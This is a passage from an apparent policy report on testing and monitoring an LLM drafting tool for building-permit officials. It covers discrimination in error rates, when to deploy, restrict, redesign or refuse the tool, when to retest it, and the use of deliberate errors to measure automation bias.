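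Pesch points out that a system that makes fewer errors than human decision-makers can still violate the ban on discrimination if its errors disproportionately affect certain people. Suppose officers working alone wrongly refuse 4% of applicants, regardless of name. With the tool, they wrongly refuse 2% of applicants with German names and 6% of those with Arabic names. If one applicant in ten has an Arabic name, the overall rate falls to 2.4% even though the rate for that group rises. The decision rule should therefore compare each group's error rate with the tool to its rate without it.

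Neighbours can lose out in the same way. If the tool reduces wrong decisions from 8% to 5.8%, wrongful refusals might fall from 5% to 2% while wrongful permits rise from 3% to 3.8%. Applicants would benefit, but there would be 76 wrongful permits a year instead of 60. Since wrongful permits are also less likely to come to light than wrongful refusals, the rule should set a separate limit for them.

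### Deploy, restrict, redesign or refuse

| Decision | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Officials decide better with the tool, or lose no more than the agreed amount, even at half the measured catch rate, and the results respect every separate limit |
| Restrict to some cases | The tool passes for types of file that the authority named in advance, such as garages, and fails for others |
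| Redesign and retest | The drafts are accurate enough, but officials miss errors for a reason the authority can fix, such as a missing link to the site plan |
| Refuse | Officials decide worse with the tool, or it causes a serious harm that no affordable change would prevent |

If the result is inconclusive, the authority should collect more data and keep the tool out of live decisions in the meantime.

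If an authority plans to restrict a tool to certain types of file, it should name them before the study or confirm the result on new files. When it tests ten types and the tool makes no difference to any of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show an improvement that luck would produce in any one type only 5% of the time.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible. That would be a mistake if those questions were also the hardest, because correct chatbot suggestions helped caseworkers most on hard questions. Excluding the chatbot makes more sense for escape routes, which a competent officer can usually check on the plans without help.

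Withholding drafts can also lead to errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians' decisions about acute respiratory failure with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction made significantly more false negative errors. If permit officers reacted similarly, they would overlook more problems in the files for which the authority withheld drafts to prevent errors. A fixed rule that care homes never get a draft may avoid this, because officers could not infer anything about a particular file from the missing draft. The authority can check whether the rule works by including care home files without drafts in the test.

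After a redesign, the retest needs files that the participants haven't seen. The authority should also limit the number of attempts, because a useless tool will eventually pass by luck if it is tested enough times.

A decision not to deploy applies only to the version the authority tested. The authority can test a later version, and reusing the stored files will make that test cheaper. The contract should let the authority leave without a penalty if the tool fails the test. Otherwise the people judging the results will also be thinking about the cost of cancelling.

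### What should trigger a new test

Pesch calls for regular audits of legal tools for the public, because both the users and the decisions they face can change. The same reason applies to tools for officials. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that organisations review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes. Neither specifies how much to retest. That depends on which part of the error formula may have changed.

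| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or document search | The accuracy test, then a short test with officials unless the drafts have hardly changed |
| New screen or workflow | The test with officials, including wrong and correct drafts |
| New law or leading judgment | The reference decisions and drafts for the affected files, and a few of these files with officials |
| New users | The test with the newcomers, with and without the tool |
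| Heavier workload | The test with officials at the new pace, with and without the tool |

Running the old and new models on the same 500 files and comparing their errors file by file is more informative than comparing two error rates. Suppose the new model avoids 30 of the old model's 50 errors but makes 20 new ones. The error rate falls only from 10% to 8%, and half of the new model's errors are ones the old model did not make, possibly of a kind officials have not seen before.

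The formula helps the authority decide how soon it needs to test its officials again. If an update cuts the share of wrong drafts to 3.8% and officials still introduce errors into 2% of the correct ones, the final error rate can't exceed the approved 5.8%, even if they sign every wrong draft. The authority could then wait a few weeks before the next test. It would still have to run the test to check that officials are making the decisions themselves and not just signing every draft.

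A change in the law needs a quicker response. Pesch considers new rules particularly challenging for LLMs because there are no past cases to train them on, and officials have no experience with such rules either. The authority should switch off LLM drafts for the affected files until experts have checked a sample.

The old answers can also become wrong. Gosciak and colleagues note that recent US legislation removed eligibility for food assistance from many immigrant groups, including refugees. A test scored against the old answers would mark caseworkers wrong for applying the new law.

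The share of new staff and the workload usually grow slowly, so the authority should set thresholds for retesting in advance. It could retest when a fifth of the users are new, or when each officer handles 20% more files than in the study. These numbers are arbitrary, but with fixed thresholds the authority doesn't have to debate whether to retest each time someone leaves.

Between tests, experts can decide a random sample of live files without seeing the draft or the official's decision. If the approved error rate is 5.8%, a quarterly sample of 60 files will contain three or four wrong decisions on average. At that error rate, eight or more would occur in only about 2% of quarters, so eight is a reasonable alarm level. If the true error rate doubled, the alarm would have about a 39% chance of going off in a given quarter and about an 87% chance of going off at least once in a year. The sample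 would probably reveal a lasting decline, but a sudden failure needs a faster warning system.

### Deliberate errors in daily work

If 10% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 60 files contains only about six wrong ones, too few to show whether officials are still catching errors. As a possible remedy, Pesch mentions that a decision-support system could sometimes include errors in its output and inform officials that it does so, which would undermine their trust in it.

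Pesch cites Gadala's thesis for this, but the passage there is more cautious. It reports that people often become less complacent when a tool fails more frequently or when its reliability varies. It also warns that too many failures lead people to distrust the tool and stop using it, and that nobody knows the best level of failure. Telling officials about the errors is Pesch's addition.

Airports have long done something similar, using software that projects images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-ray images of real bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of data from a European airport where the software added a fake item to the images of 2.9% of bags. The 728 screeners knew about the fake items and received immediate feedback. After finding one, they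 had to examine the same bag again without it.

Screeners who found more fake items also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. The fake items are therefore a useful measure of performance, though they overstate it, because screeners found them more often than the real items (79%). Buser and colleagues did not compare airports with and without fake items, so their study doesn't show that the practice keeps screeners alert.

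*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of that. It describes an experiment on a platform where people label medical images of white blood cells. In the unlabelled images, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and gave feedback on them. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled ones.

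Epping and colleagues describe the result as a more balanced trade-off between misses and false alarms. People had probably become more willing to call a cell cancerous, but not necessarily better at recognising one. A similar shift among permit officials could cancel the benefit of deliberate errors. Suppose deliberate errors cut *a*, the chance that a wrong draft leads to a wrong decision, from 40% to 20%, but raise *u*, the chance that a correct draft leads to a wrong decision, from 2% to 5%. The overall error rate would rise from 5.8% to 6.5%, because correct drafts are nine times as common as wrong ones. An authority should therefore test deliberate errors like any other feature before making them permanent.

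Adding reviewers is not a reliable alternative when errors are rare. In a laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. The majority verdict of seven students missed even more, because most of them made the same mistake. Similarly, a second official who signs off a permit could miss the same errors as the first.

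Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose deliberately putting errors into AI output in offices and hospitals. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In their example, an LLM drafts doctors' emails to patients and puts a small medical error into one draft in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the system blocks it and shows a warning. The paper also outlines a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but reports no results.

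It is hard to decide how often a permit office should plant deliberate errors in the drafts. At one draft in a thousand, an officer with 200 files a year would see one every five years, which is too rarely to keep anyone alert. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the officer would see about six a year. Buser and colleagues found that even a moderately reliable score takes roughly 100 fake items per screener, which would take this officer about 17 years at the airport's rate. The authority can therefore use the results to judge the office as a whole, but not to appraise or discipline individuals.

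The main danger is that a deliberate error reaches a real applicant. If an authority put errors into 60 of its 2,000 drafts a year and officers missed 40% of them, they would sign 24 wrong decisions. A technical block can stop those decisions from going out, but it can't stop an officer from phoning an architect to say the application will fail. Officers also have to check the file again with the original draft, which may contain a real error, but after finding the deliberate one they may assume the rest is fine. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where screeners may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake item.

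Hunter and colleagues accept that some work is too dangerous for drills outside a training environment. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, teach them to reject good advice, or drive them to use unmonitored chatbots. Using unmonitored chatbots would be particularly bad in a permit office, because applicants' data could go to an outside company.

A safer method is to put complete closed files into the officers' normal queue. Some airports test screeners of checked luggage in a similar way, by showing them recorded images of whole bags between the real ones. Experts can check the files for realism beforehand, and no applicant is waiting for the decision. Some of the files should come with correct drafts, as in the original study. Sixty one-hour files would take only about 60 hours a year. Officers may learn to recognise the test files, so the authority should replace them regularly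 and change the dates.

Officers should know that the queue contains test files, and they need specific information about the results. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that users disliked vague warnings that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew, and it advises against repeating such warnings. This finding concerns users' preferences, not how many errors they catch. Still, a specific result such as "last quarter, the drafts left out ten neighbours' objections and we missed seven of them" tells an officer what to look for in the next file.
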